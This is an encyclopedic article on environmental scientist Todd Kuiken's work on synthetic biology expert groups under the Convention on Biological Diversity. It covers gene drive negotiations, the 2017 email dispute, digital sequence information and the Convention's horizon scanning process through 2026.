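# Todd Kuiken and the synthetic biology negotiations under the Convention on Biological Diversity

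## The Convention's expert groups and Kuiken's role in them

Todd Kuiken is an American environmental scientist and policy analyst. He has served on expert groups that advise the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, on synthetic biology. Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of organisms and genetic material using engineering methods. Since 2010, governments have been discussing under the treaty whether the field needs its own rules. Kuiken took part as an outside expert, first from a Washington research institute and then from a university. He did not represent the United States, which is not a Party to the treaty.

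### The treaty and its protocols

The Convention came out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It aims to conserve biological diversity, to use it sustainably, and to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. Keiper and Atanassova (2020), in *Regulation of Synthetic Biology*, count 196 Parties, the states bound by the Convention, with only the United States and the Holy See outside. Both authors worked for the chemical company BASF, and Keiper represented a European industry association on the Convention's expert groups, so their account comes from one side of the debate.

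Two agreements under the Convention apply to synthetic biology. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 regulates living modified organisms, which are organisms given a new combination of genetic material through modern biotechnology. Before a country admits such an organism for release into the environment, it must receive enough information to carry out a risk assessment, and it may decide on a precautionary basis. The use of modern biotechnology brings an organism under the Protocol, whatever its traits. Keiper and Atanassova argue that this test is outdated because some gene editing produces changes that could also arise by ordinary mutation.

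The Nagoya Protocol deals with access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them. Synthetic biology complicates this because a laboratory can sometimes work from a DNA sequence in a database without handling the plant or microbe it came from. The Convention's term for such data is digital sequence information.

The United States is not a Party to the Convention and has no vote in the negotiations, but State Department officials have sat on the expert groups under the heading "other governments".

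### How a question becomes a decision

The Conference of the Parties (COP) makes the Convention's decisions. A scientific advisory body (SBSTTA) prepares many of them. When a subject needs specialists, the COP can set up an Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group, a temporary panel with a fixed list of tasks.

In the 2014–2016 cycle, for example, COP12 created an expert group on synthetic biology when it met in South Korea in October 2014. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2015), the secretariat then called for written submissions and received 30: 18 from Parties, one from a non-Party and 11 from organisations. It ran an online forum from April to July 2015 and summarised the submissions and the forum discussion for the experts, who met in Montreal for five days that September.

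Their report went to SBSTTA the following April. In *Synthetic biology debate ahead of biodiversity treaty's top meeting*, Edward Hammond describes delegates there working through a draft decision that drew on the report. Hammond had an interest of his own, having sat on the expert group for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. Keiper and Atanassova liken SBSTTA meetings to "mini-COPs" because they produce the text that Parties go on to negotiate. COP13 made the final decision in Cancún in December 2016.

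Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the secretariat chooses among them in consultation with SBSTTA's bureau, its steering committee. For the 2015 group, the COP wanted five to eight experts from each of the five UN regions. The secretariat also considered gender balance and how active each nominee had been in the online forum. Forty experts attended: 29 from Parties, one from the US government and ten from organisations. The organisations included the European Association for Bioindustries, the Royal Society and the ETC Group, a long-standing critic of synthetic biology. Nobody represented indigenous peoples and local communities, and the group recorded its regret about their absence.

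By the next renewal, there were more outside nominees than seats. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2019) records 54 nominations from Parties and 27 from observers. Organisations made 18 of the 27 observer nominations, and nine of their nominees got a place. By then the secretariat had begun to apply a formal conflict-of-interest procedure.

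An expert group adopts a report, which goes to SBSTTA and the COP as non-binding advice. In 2019, for instance, the experts discussed at length whether synthetic biology met the Convention's criteria for a "new and emerging issue", a formal status, but left the decision to those bodies. The experts still influence the wording from which negotiation starts.

The reports are also collective documents. Where members disagree, they usually refer to "some members" without naming them. The reports' conclusions are therefore the group's and do not show what Kuiken or any other individual argued.

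### What the 2015 and 2017 groups concluded

Synthetic biology reached the Convention in 2010. That year researchers reported the first self-replicating bacterial cell with a fully synthetic chromosome, and Keiper and Atanassova say the publicity, including headlines about man creating life, triggered the new discussions. *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), by the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, also dates their start to 2010. That coalition, which includes Friends of the Earth and the ETC Group, regarded the 2014 decision as a landmark because it stressed precaution and risk assessment.

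The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Past Activities 2015-2016* lists the seven tasks the COP gave the first expert group. The experts were to work towards an operational definition of synthetic biology, compare the organisms it produces with living modified organisms, and identify its likely benefits and risks. They also had to consider how it relates to biodiversity, collect good practice in risk assessment, and judge whether existing rules were adequate, both individually and together.

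The group began by defining synthetic biology, at the suggestion of its chair, Martin Batič of Slovenia. The agreed text describes it as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" that applies science, technology and engineering so that people can more quickly understand, design, make or alter genetic material, organisms and biological systems. The wording borrows from a definition by three scientific committees of the European Commission. The COP had asked for criteria of inclusion and exclusion, but the definition doesn't explicitly include either. It also doesn't give regulators a clear line between synthetic biology and older genetic engineering. The group's stated purpose was the narrower one of helping Parties carry out the treaty.

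The group's most legally important finding was that organisms from current and near-future applications of synthetic biology are similar to living modified organisms as the Cartagena Protocol defines them. If that is right, a regulatory system already exists for most of what laboratories are likely to release. The experts could not say whether certain organisms in early research would meet the definition, and they noted that specialists may not agree on whether a protocell, a simple cell-like structure, is alive.

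The group used "components" for the non-living parts that go into a synthetic biology process, such as a DNA molecule, and "products" for the non-living results, such as a chemical. Both are within the Convention's scope but outside the Cartagena Protocol's. Some members added that national biosafety law might not cover them either.

The group split on risk assessment. Some members thought existing methods were sufficient, since assessors already handle uncertainty in stages and a carefully engineered organism may behave more predictably. Others pointed to changes so deep that an assessor may have no familiar unmodified organism to compare against. The two positions partly address different questions, since engineers may know very well what traits they have built into a microbe and still know little about what it will do in a lake. The report makes a similar point, noting that engineering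 aims at predictable characteristics but uncertainty about effects on biodiversity may still rise.

The group sent SBSTTA twelve proposals, including one that the COP consider adopting the definition. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the ad hoc technical expert group on synthetic biology* (2017), COP13 instead considered the definition useful "as a starting point" for technical discussion and took note of the finding on living modified organisms. On the disputed question, the COP took a middle position that the Cartagena Protocol's approach to risk assessment was a good basis, but the methods might need updating.

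COP13 also extended the group's mandate. The second round drew 29 submissions, and the online forum ran from July to October 2017 before the experts met in Montreal from 5 to 8 December. The group's new tasks, listed in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Past Activities 2017-2018*, were more specific: to identify any living organisms, existing or in development, that fall outside the Cartagena definition; to evaluate the tools available for detecting and monitoring the products of synthetic biology; and to review whether recent technical advances could affect biodiversity in unexpected ways.

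Kuiken (2018), in *Recent “Biotech” Policy Developments*, a slide talk subtitled "The Boring Stuff", quotes the observation in the group's report that modified algae used to make chemicals might need relatively open ponds, because they need sunlight. He also cites the first outdoor trial of engineered algae approved by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which the researchers found that the modification did not change the strain's impact on native algae. Open ponds matter for regulation because they weaken the usual distinction between contained industrial use and release into the environment.

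Keiper and Atanassova wrote in 2020 that almost ten years of work under the Convention had not identified any living modified organism outside the Cartagena Protocol's scope. Parties evidently still considered the question open, since COP14 asked the experts to consider again, at their 2019 meeting, whether any organisms fall outside the Protocol's definition. COP14 also agreed that the Convention needed regular horizon scanning, a systematic search for new technical developments. The 2015 group had proposed a similar standing process to monitor the state of knowledge.

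### Kuiken's route into the process

Kuiken first worked on mercury, starting with a research assistantship at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1999, according to his 2020 curriculum vitae, *Todd Kuiken, Ph.D*. For his doctorate, which he completed at Tennessee Technological University in 2007, he studied how mercury moves between the ground and the air in the eastern United States, and the policy implications. This work included a year of measurements in a Tennessee state forest.

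From 2008 to 2016, Kuiken worked at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a policy research institute in Washington, where he led its Synthetic Biology Project. He came to the subject from ecology and asked what engineered organisms might do outdoors. In 2012, he and three others, including Genya Dana, published a short article in *Nature* titled "Four steps to avoid a synthetic biology disaster".

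The National Science Foundation gave $224,000 in 2013 for a project to work out what research the field needed. The project produced *Creating a Research Agenda for the Ecological Implications of Synthetic Biology*, a 2014 report by Kuiken and four co-authors, and a journal article on how to shape research into ecological risk. His university describes the report as the first agenda of its kind. The report addressed how an organism behaves in an ecosystem, the part of the risk question that the 2015 expert group would find most uncertain.

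Kuiken gave a talk on the ecological implications of synthetic biology at the Convention's meetings in October 2014, the same month that COP12 set up the expert group. According to his university biography, the Genetic Engineering and Society Center's *Todd Kuiken*, his Wilson Center work led "in part" to his appointment. Besides the research agenda, that work included a series of reports on environmental impacts and a programme with do-it-yourself biologists, people who do biology outside conventional institutions.

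In 2016 he moved to North Carolina State University's Genetic Engineering and Society Center as a senior research scholar. While there, he joined a task force on synthetic biology at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). He later went to the Congressional Research Service, which writes policy analysis for the US Congress.

### Which groups he sat on

Kuiken attended the 2015 meeting as one of 40 experts. The participant list gives the Wilson Center as his nominating organisation. Genya Dana, a fellow American who had written with him about ecological risk in 2012, attended as the State Department's expert, but Kuiken did not represent the US government.

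Kuiken probably attended the group's December 2017 meeting, but this is not certain. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nomination of experts to participate in the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group* (2017) shows that the COP had extended the existing group and that the secretariat sought only replacements for experts who could no longer serve. A sitting member would ordinarily have stayed on. But the year before, Kuiken had left the institute that nominated him, and his 2018 slides show only that he had read the group's report.

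The secretariat renewed the expert group's membership in 2019. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Composition of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2019) lists Kuiken among the nine experts from organisations, this time for North Carolina State University. The report of the June meeting in Montreal confirms that he attended.

Neither Kuiken nor his former university appears on the Convention's member list for the 2023–2024 group. Jennifer Shinen of the State Department, who had also served in 2019, held the US government's seat. Several other participants in the 2015 meeting did return, including Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute and Ricarda Steinbrecher of the Federation of German Scientists.

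Nominations for the 2026 group closed on 19 December 2025. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, relayed the secretariat's call for nominations, which especially encouraged people who had not served on the Convention's synthetic biology groups before. That preference would have counted against Kuiken, and it is unclear whether anyone nominated him.

He also belonged to a separate expert group on risk assessment under the Cartagena Protocol. His 2020 curriculum vitae lists both memberships without dates, but the university biography describes the risk assessment post as the more recent. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on Risk Assessment* (2020) shows that the group was considering whether there should be further guidance on organisms with engineered gene drives, which are genetic elements built to spread a trait through a wild population by being inherited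 more often than normal. When Kuiken spoke at the IUCN's congress in Marseille in September 2021, his IUCN speaker page, *Dr Todd Kuiken*, still listed him as a member of both groups.

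## What Kuiken has argued about the negotiations

### The 2013 review comments

Two years before Kuiken joined the first expert group, he reviewed one of the papers that helped lead to it. The Convention's secretariat had drafted a study of how synthetic biology might help or harm biodiversity, so that SBSTTA could consider whether the field was a "new and emerging issue". Reviewers had until 20 September 2013 to comment.

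Kuiken (2013), then at the Wilson Center, objected mainly to the draft's loose use of the term "synthetic biology". He wrote that synthetic biology had no clear definition, so many statements in the draft blurred the lines between it, genetic engineering and biotechnology in general. The distinction mattered because a list of risks drawn from all of biotechnology would make the case for treating synthetic biology separately look stronger than it was. He asked that the discussion follow the Convention's criteria for new and emerging issues.

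Kuiken objected to two passages in particular. One presented de-extinction, the attempt to bring back extinct species, as an application of synthetic biology. He replied that there was no evidence anyone had used or would use synthetic biology for this, and that most of the work would rely on older genetic engineering and DNA sequencing. The other passage, in a discussion of biosecurity, cited a CIA document that Kuiken pointed out did not mention synthetic biology. He accepted that there were legitimate security concerns and asked for more detail on what the cited experiments had done.

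The CIA comment was a factual correction, but the de-extinction comment included a prediction that now looks less accurate. *Synthetic Biology and the United Nations* (Lai, Canavan and colleagues, 2019), which Kuiken co-wrote, reported that discussions under the treaty on trade in endangered species had turned to the status of de-extinct species, including any created through synthetic biology.

His main objection was also hard to apply consistently. Even his own institute, the Wilson Center, had trouble drawing the line he wanted the secretariat to draw. The May 2014 version of the Convention on Biological Diversity's study records a dispute over succinic acid that the company Myriant planned to make with altered microbes. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, told the secretariat that Myriant had used only standard gene deletion and selection. But both a 2012 Wilson Center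 publication and the trade group itself had listed the acid as a product of synthetic biology.

Other reviewers were harsher. Danos (2013), commenting for a University of Edinburgh research centre, wrote that the document had "failed in its review aims". According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's revised text, the secretariat took the 2013 comments into account.

Confusion over the term "synthetic biology" continued at SBSTTA's 2014 meeting in Montreal, where one delegate admitted he was no longer sure what it meant. Genetic Literacy Project's *'Synthetic biology' is difficult to define, even for experts* (2014) relays Kuiken's explanation that the favoured techniques kept changing. Two years earlier, many synthetic biologists had embraced Gibson assembly, a way of joining pieces of DNA. By 2014 the excitement was about CRISPR, a genome editing technique.

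### The case for a broad scope

Campaigners thought the same uncertainty called for wider and stricter rules. In *Synthetic biology*, Paul and Ribeiro (2016) argued that nobody had an adequate method for assessing the new organisms. They wrote that automated processes can produce thousands of slight variations on one organism, and they shared the concern of some 2015 expert group members that assessors might have nothing familiar to compare the results with. They wanted all living organisms from synthetic biology to count as living modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol. They also wanted governments to prohibit the use of any that fell outside the protocol until suitable rules existed.

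Paul and Ribeiro also wanted the Convention to cover indirect effects. They argued that if a company sells synthetic vanilla, an assessment should include the effects on vanilla growers and on biodiversity where they farm.

The International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology likewise took a broad view of synthetic biology, including genome-edited crops, insects and animals in its 2016 briefing. Negotiators also considered a proposal to withhold approval for field tests and commercial releases until a global legal framework exists. The proposal appears in one Convention on Biological Diversity draft in square brackets, which mark text that Parties have not agreed.

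The vanilla example partly supports both sides. Growers could lose income whether or not the yeast in the factory counted as synthetic biology, so a narrow definition could leave out a real effect. But SBSTTA had to decide whether synthetic biology posed a new kind of problem, and the lost income is weak evidence that it did, because older techniques could also cause it.

### The 2017 email dispute

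By the end of 2016, the argument had moved to gene drives. That December, 170 civil society groups called for a moratorium on developing, testing and releasing them. COP13 did not adopt one, Scientific American reported in *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. The COP13 decision, published in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, noted that earlier precautionary advice could also apply to some organisms containing gene drives.

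A year later Kuiken became a target of the campaign. Edward Hammond, who had resigned from the expert group, obtained Kuiken's emails under freedom of information law and published them just before the group's December 2017 meeting. *Is there really a covert manipulation of U.N. discussions about regulating gene drives?* (Cohen, 2017) reports that the emails showed a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, working with Kuiken and other members to recruit scientists to the Convention's online forum, and coordinating replies to posts that criticised gene drives. The firm worked for Target Malaria, a research consortium funded by the Gates Foundation, and later received $1.6 million directly from the foundation.

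Corporate Europe Observatory's *Gene Drive Files reveal covert lobbying tactics influence UN expert* (2017) alleged that three academic members of the expert group had helped coordinate the effort without declaring their employers' financial interests in gene drives. It called for conflict-of-interest rules like those the secretariat was applying by 2019.

Kuiken rejected the accusations and told Cohen that his critics were trying to slander him. He said he had invited researchers he knew to join the forum and saw nothing wrong with bringing scientists into the conversation. He argued that nobody could influence the forum covertly because anyone could apply to join. Open membership answers a complaint about exclusion, but Hammond objected to a firm that monitored the discussion and told participants what to reply. Other people in the forum could not see that prompting.

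The critics' larger claim, that Emerging Ag was manipulating the UN process, went beyond the evidence. Vice's *Nature Editorial Juxtaposes FOIA Email Release With Illegal Hacking* found no proof that the firm had swayed the official discussions. Robert Friedman, another expert group member whom the critics singled out, said the groups calling for a moratorium were also extremely well organised. Nina Holland of Corporate Europe Observatory replied that those groups never had comparable resources.

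Cohen's article describes Kuiken as a current member of the expert group, so he had kept his seat after leaving the Wilson Center. It also includes a clarification that he supported research on gene drives but not necessarily their use.

### The moratorium dispute at COP14

The question returned at COP14 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018. A draft decision asked governments to "refrain from" releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even in experiments. Scientists responded in an open letter, published by the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, that governments should not rule out a tool before anyone could fully evaluate its drawbacks and benefits. The Royal Society (2018) called a moratorium premature.

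Kuiken did not side with either camp. "This is a lobbying game on both sides, to put it bluntly," he told MIT Technology Review, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *United Nations Considers a Test Ban on Evolution-Warping Gene Drives*. The Gates Foundation was paying public relations agencies to distribute the scientists' letter, and many of the signatories received funding from the foundation. Kuiken said he had been asked to sign but declined because he was a technical adviser to the UN. After the previous year's dispute, signing would have given his critics another reason to question his independence.

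Some of the competing texts in a working draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity were close. One version had governments "consider" releases only after case-by-case risk assessments, while the other had them "avoid" releases until such assessments were complete. Both made release depend on an assessment, but the second started from a presumption against release.

The Parties chose the first approach. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) credits African states with persuading them to reject wording that resembled a moratorium. However, Moloo (2018) notes that African civil society organisations were among those who wanted a full moratorium on releases.

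The final decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, calls for a precautionary approach and sets three conditions for considering any release, including an experimental one:

- Scientifically sound risk assessments, case by case, have taken place.
- Measures to avoid or minimise harm are in place, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, someone has "sought or obtained" the consent, or the "approval and involvement", of indigenous peoples and local communities who may be affected.

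The decision is weaker than a ban. It only "calls upon" governments to act, its consent condition depends on national law, and the phrase "sought or obtained" could cover a developer who asks for consent and doesn't get it. Campaigners still welcomed the result, and *United Nations Hits the Brakes on Gene Drives* (2018), by Friends of the Earth International and ETC Group, called it a landmark. Researchers had also avoided the moratorium they feared, so both sides could present the text as a success.

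COP14 did not settle the scope of synthetic biology. Intellectual Property Watch's *Gene Editing Divides UN Biodiversity Convention Members* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether to name genome editing in the paragraph on horizon scanning. The final paragraph doesn't mention it, but the instructions for the next expert group cover genome editing applications only where they "relate to synthetic biology". The experts therefore had to decide where the boundary of synthetic biology lay, which Kuiken had asked about in 2013.

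### What he told researchers

In his 2018 slides on biotechnology policy, Kuiken noted that a single report contained at least 12 definitions of synthetic biology. In early 2019, he argued in *Biology in (or creating?) a World Without Borders* that governance was struggling to keep pace because the technology changes once governments reach consensus, if they ever do. Gene drives raise questions that one country's regulator cannot settle alone, since organisms carrying them may cross borders.

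His solution was for more scientists to take part. He told his audience that the process "desperately needs more voices" from people researching synthetic biology and gene drives, and urged them to join the next online forum. They would need a nomination and a signed letter from a department head or dean. Kuiken called this simple, and it probably was for a university researcher. It would be harder for someone without an institution, so the forum was less open than his earlier description suggested.

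One of his slides misstates the expert groups' findings by putting the "organisms, components and products" of current synthetic biology under the definition of living modified organisms. The 2015 group had applied that definition only to organisms, and had placed non-living components and products outside the Cartagena Protocol.

In a 2019 article, Lai and colleagues made the appeal for participation to a wider scientific readership. Kuiken was one of eight authors and one of three corresponding authors, and the article disclosed his seat on the expert group. Kuiken and his co-authors argued that synthetic biologists should follow the debate and take part because decisions under the Convention could restrict their work. For example, if Parties classified the field as a new and emerging issue, they could develop separate guidance and risk assessments, which might limit or even stop some research.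 The authors complained that the expert group had not yet carried out the robust assessment against the criteria that the COP had requested. Kuiken had asked for this assessment in 2013, and COP14 had recently told the experts to help complete it.

The article treats the risks of release as serious. Engineers can make a microbe depend on a nutrient it will not find outdoors, or build in a genetic "kill switch". But cells may evolve to escape these controls, through mutation or by picking up genes from other organisms.

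The article overstates the Convention's reach on liability. It warns that a researcher or institution whose organism caused damage "would be held as liable under the convention". The relevant agreement is a supplementary protocol, which had 42 Parties at the time. It requires states to provide for liability in their own law, so a researcher's liability would depend on the country.

### Digital sequence information

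Lai and colleagues wrote most about ownership. The Nagoya Protocol lets a country set terms for access to its plants and microbes, and provider countries fear that researchers who work from sequences alone will avoid those terms. In his 2019 talk, Kuiken said the question was whether digital sequence information is equivalent to physical material, and noted that the text from SBSTTA's July 2018 meeting was entirely in brackets. COP14 responded by commissioning four studies and setting up an expert group.

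The article's objection is that it may be impossible in practice to say which country a piece of data came from, because researchers often use only part of a sequence and the same sequence can occur in several species. Patents do not always reveal the origin either. The authors worried that strict rules would hinder the commercial use of publicly funded research or encourage people to find ways around them.

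These are good reasons to doubt a system that tracks each sequence, but they do not show that users should pay nothing. Kuiken seems to have accepted this. His slides present the findings of an assessment he had worked on for a separate treaty on crop genetic resources. The assessment recommended exploring new forms of benefit sharing.

### Consent to gene drives

In another article that year, *Articulating 'free, prior and informed consent' (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*, George, Kuiken and Delborne (2019) asked what the consent condition from COP14 should mean in practice. FPIC comes from disputes over Indigenous land. It requires outsiders to approach a community without coercion, before the activity begins and with adequate information, and then to get the community's approval.

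They argue that regulators want field data before approving a release, but that collecting those data may itself require a release. If experiments cannot settle the risk beforehand, they reason, the decision has to take local knowledge and values into account. They ask developers to be as open about uncertainties as about benefits and to discuss alternatives, including doing nothing. They also want communities to help choose a project's goals and methods, and to be asked for consent repeatedly as it develops. They expect early involvement to make a sudden withdrawal of consent less likely, though developers may fear sharing that power.

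Their best example is Mice Against Ticks, a project to reduce Lyme disease around Martha's Vineyard in Massachusetts. After consulting islanders, the researchers chose a method that does not use a gene drive. The authors concede that the islanders and researchers are closer in culture and wealth than communities and researchers in other projects. They also discuss a partnership developing gene drive mice for islands, in which all three authors had taken part. The partnership had held a workshop for interested groups but had not included the communities where a release might happen.

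The article is less convincing on the Convention's position. It traces an evolution from consent that "might be warranted" in 2017, through "where appropriate" in 2018, to assessment "involving the whole community" in 2019. Only the 2018 wording is from the Parties. The other two phrases come from expert group reports, so the sequence does not show governments strengthening the requirement. The authors acknowledge that the requirement would need national legislation to become enforceable.

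Some gene drive developers prefer the term "community agreement" to "consent". *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, from a meeting that Target Malaria co-organised, gives two reasons. Participants thought "consent" too closely tied to individual rights in medical research, and they noted that Target Malaria was not working in areas with recognised indigenous peoples. The second reason is weaker because George and colleagues had already extended the principle of consent to local communities in general. The wording could matter to a village that wants to refuse, because the workshop understood "agreement" as a two-way discussion.

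### Advice to the United States

In *Moving towards gene drive field trials*, published in November 2020, Kuiken recommended that the United States evaluate whether to join the international treaties it had stayed out of. Some of the applications it was funding were for use abroad, and others might cross its borders. He thought existing US regulations could probably handle gene drives, although it was still unclear which agency would have the final say over a gene drive mouse.

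Kuiken was most insistent about ecological research, the subject that had brought him into the field. The Environmental Protection Agency was offering $4.4 million for research on assessing new biotechnology products, and it was unclear whether any of it would go to gene drives, while the military's Safe Genes programme had received $65 million. He proposed dedicated research stations modelled on a site in Ontario where scientists manipulate small lakes and study how the whole ecosystem responds. He wanted funders to pay for this work alongside gene drive development rather than afterwards.

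Kuiken's next major text on the Convention was *Convention on Biological Diversity* (January 2023), a short Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The service is nonpartisan, so the briefing sets out issues that Congress may wish to consider and makes no recommendations. It is not a statement of his own views, and it does not repeat his earlier suggestion about joining treaties. Its emphasis on US investment and "strategic" competitiveness reflects the interests of its readers.

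The briefing explains that the United States has no vote and limited ability to negotiate wording. Decisions under the Convention may still affect where American researchers and companies can operate and how others use their products. Kuiken picked out three decisions from the December 2022 UN biodiversity conference.

One set up a regular process for horizon scanning, which he expected to capture research that US public and private money had paid for.

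Another decision, under the Cartagena Protocol, began work on voluntary guidance for assessing the risks of organisms with engineered gene drives, with a focus on mosquitoes. Kuiken suggested that American expertise could help frame later decisions. Parties meeting in Cali welcomed the finished guidance in 2024, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research. The network supports such research and praised the guidance for its case-by-case approach.

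The remaining decision set up a process to create a multilateral mechanism for sharing the benefits of digital sequence information. It left existing obligations under the Nagoya Protocol unchanged, but the briefing warned that the new system could affect US access to sequence data, including data in databases that Americans had helped to build. In Cali, Parties agreed that larger companies in sectors that rely on such data should pay a share of their profits or revenue into a common fund. Payments depend on a company's size and earnings, so nobody has to trace each sequence to its country of origin, which Lai and colleagues had identified as a problem. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Contributions are voluntary, and companies in countries outside the Convention, including the United States, are also invited to contribute.

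## How the Convention scans for new developments

The Parties took four years to set up the horizon scanning process that Kuiken described to Congress in January 2023. In decision 14/19, adopted in 2018, COP14 agreed that the Convention needed "broad and regular" scanning, monitoring and assessment of new technology. The aim was to review new information on how synthetic biology might help or harm the objectives of the Convention and its two protocols. COP14 left the procedure open and asked the next expert group to recommend options.

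### The 2019 proposals

That group, which included Kuiken, met in Montreal from 4 to 7 June 2019 and began with a survey of its own. The Convention on Biological Diversity's report of the meeting lists seven trends:

- more field testing
- techniques that modify organisms directly in the field
- a shift towards environmental, conservation, farming and health uses
- more sophisticated methods, including artificial intelligence (AI)
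- temporary modification of organisms, for example with RNA sprays
- molecules made from building blocks that standard biology does not use
- non-biological uses, such as data storage

The experts also noted that engineered sorghum with a more digestible protein was in early field trials, while gene drive mosquitoes and stress-resistant corals were still in the laboratory.

A scan also needs a defined scope, which the group only partly provided. It reaffirmed that most of the organisms scientists had developed or were working on were living modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol, and it agreed that protocells were not alive. But members disagreed about organisms whose genomes had been edited with proteins, without introducing any genetic material.

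The group made even less progress on whether synthetic biology was a "new and emerging issue", the assessment Kuiken had asked for in 2013. Members agreed that the field was relevant to the Convention. The report records a range of views on the other criteria, such as new evidence of unexpected and significant effects on biodiversity.

The experts proposed a more definite procedure with four steps: gather information, compile and synthesise it, assess it, and report the outcome. The secretariat would coordinate the first two steps, and a multidisciplinary expert group would carry out most of the other two. SBSTTA would review the results, and the cycle would repeat between one COP and the next. The experts also proposed outside review of the drafts and a consistent method, so that people could compare results over time. There is no record of which of these proposals Kuiken himself supported.

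In decision 15/31 of December 2022, the Parties adopted the same four steps and created the multidisciplinary group, but they agreed to only one cycle. SBSTTA would then review how well the process had worked and recommend whether to extend it.

### The 2023–2024 cycle

The new group first met from 11 to 14 July 2023. It decided that its members would choose the topics while the secretariat separately reviewed the scientific literature from 2012 to 2023. The secretariat compiled a list of 54 trends and issues for members to choose from. It drew on written submissions, an online forum held that March, the 2019 report and a technical survey the Convention had published.

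Between 31 August and 18 September, each expert could nominate up to five items, either from the list or new ones. Each nomination was to include the item's likely effects on the Convention's three objectives, an estimate of when it might be released or have an effect, and supporting documents. The Convention's *Closed multidisciplinary AHTEG Forum*, the group's working page, records 96 submissions from 31 members, or about three each. The experts picked 33 of the 54 listed items and added four of their own, making a shortlist of 37. The secretariat's later note to SBSTTA mentions only three additions, but a total of 37 requires four. The first cut seems to have removed only the 21 items that nobody nominated.

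The next cut was more selective. At an online meeting in October, the group combined its members' individual priorities through a standard scoring method and kept 17 items. Members then indicated which of those they most wanted to examine closely. The Convention on Biological Diversity's note to SBSTTA, which reproduces the outcomes of the group's 2024 report, names the five they selected, in no order of importance:

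- self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, which are designed to pass from animal to animal
- self-limiting insect systems, in which the engineered trait is meant to die out
- engineered gene drives to control invasive species and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes
- the integration of AI and machine learning
- inequity in the participation of developing countries

The group included the fifth item, which is not a technology, because most development takes place in richer countries, while some field tests and their consequences may occur elsewhere.

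After another round of submissions and an online forum in November, the experts met in Montreal from 29 January to 2 February 2024 to assess the five. They concluded that new applications, and AI in particular, were advancing faster than regulation and risk assessment. They also thought cross-border effects had become a crucial question, especially for organisms designed to spread.

The group ran out of time for the other 12 items, so the secretariat published the experts' submissions on them, without an assessment, as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Additional prioritized trends and issues in synthetic biology* (2024). Some of these applications were already well advanced. In North America, Pivot Bio was selling engineered bacteria that supply nitrogen to maize, and regulators were reviewing an American chestnut tree engineered to resist blight. The material is uneven. For example,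 nobody had supplied information about the limits of current knowledge on microbes that clean up pollution.

The literature review was late too. It was out for peer review until 1 March, a month after the experts' last meeting, so they could not have used the final version.

The secretariat reviewed the cycle and found that the group had completed all four steps but that monitoring might need more work. After only one cycle, nobody had yet been able to follow a topic from one round to the next. The secretariat proposed seven steps for any future cycle, including a separate step for choosing priorities, followed by a second round of information gathering.

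Kuiken is not on this group's member list, and there is no documented contribution by him to the cycle.

### What COP16 changed

When the Parties met in Cali in October 2024, they had to decide whether to run the process again. *COP16 Dispatch* (Baldwin and Zahir, 2024), written by student delegates of the Ecological Society of America, describes the negotiations. Many developing countries, mostly African, said that synthetic biology technologies often reach their regions first and that they needed their own experts to assess the risks. Argentina and a number of mainly Western countries replied that existing risk assessment was sufficient and that further monitoring would drain the Convention's resources. They also argued that monitoring should stop because synthetic biology did not meet the criteria for an emerging issue. The 2019 group had not reached that conclusion; its members had disagreed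 about most of the criteria.

In decision 16/21, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity mentioned horizon scanning only in the preamble, where they noted the work of the previous cycle. They did not order a second cycle or adopt the seven-step method.

The Parties centred the work on capacity-building. Their decision called for a thematic action plan to help countries, especially developing ones, gain the skills, technology and knowledge to carry out and assess synthetic biology. It also established a new expert group and commissioned an independent scientific study for the group to use.

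The new group had to identify the current and potential benefits of synthetic biology, and then the potential positive and negative impacts of the latest developments. It had to relate them to the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the set of 23 targets for 2030 that the Parties adopted in 2022. Like its predecessor, the group would look at new technology, but its mandate put more emphasis on benefits and did not provide for a repeating cycle.

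### The May 2026 meeting

Twenty-eight experts attended the group's meeting in Montreal from 19 to 22 May 2026. According to the Convention's report, 16 came from Parties, one from a non-Party and eight from observer organisations. Indigenous peoples and local communities, women's organisations and youth organisations had one expert each. Five others could not attend. It is unclear whether Kuiken took part in the group.

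All 33 appointed experts had filled in interest disclosure forms, and six declared potential conflicts. One worked for a company developing biotechnology products, and another was an inventor on an active gene drive patent. The secretariat judged that none of the disclosed interests prevented anyone from taking part objectively.

The independent study caused more trouble. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's note for SBSTTA, the secretariat had chosen three Brazilian bodies to write it: the Brazilian Association of Bioinnovation and two institutes of the National Service for Industrial Training. Before the authors presented their work, the Third World Network wrote on behalf of eight civil society organisations to raise concerns about possible conflicts of interest at the bodies responsible and how these might affect the study's quality.

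The experts concluded that the study was not rigorous or comprehensive enough to inform their discussions. They made several specific objections:

- The search terms had influenced the results of the literature review.
- The authors had excluded articles on the basis of journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.
- The survey had too few respondents, and it was doubtful how representative they were.
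- The method for judging what synthetic biology could contribute to the Framework's targets was weak.

These faults would matter no matter who wrote the study. The experts did accept that some of its findings from the literature matched trends from earlier rounds. They asked for more time and resources for any future study and its peer review, although this one had already received comments from 15 Parties and 11 organisations.

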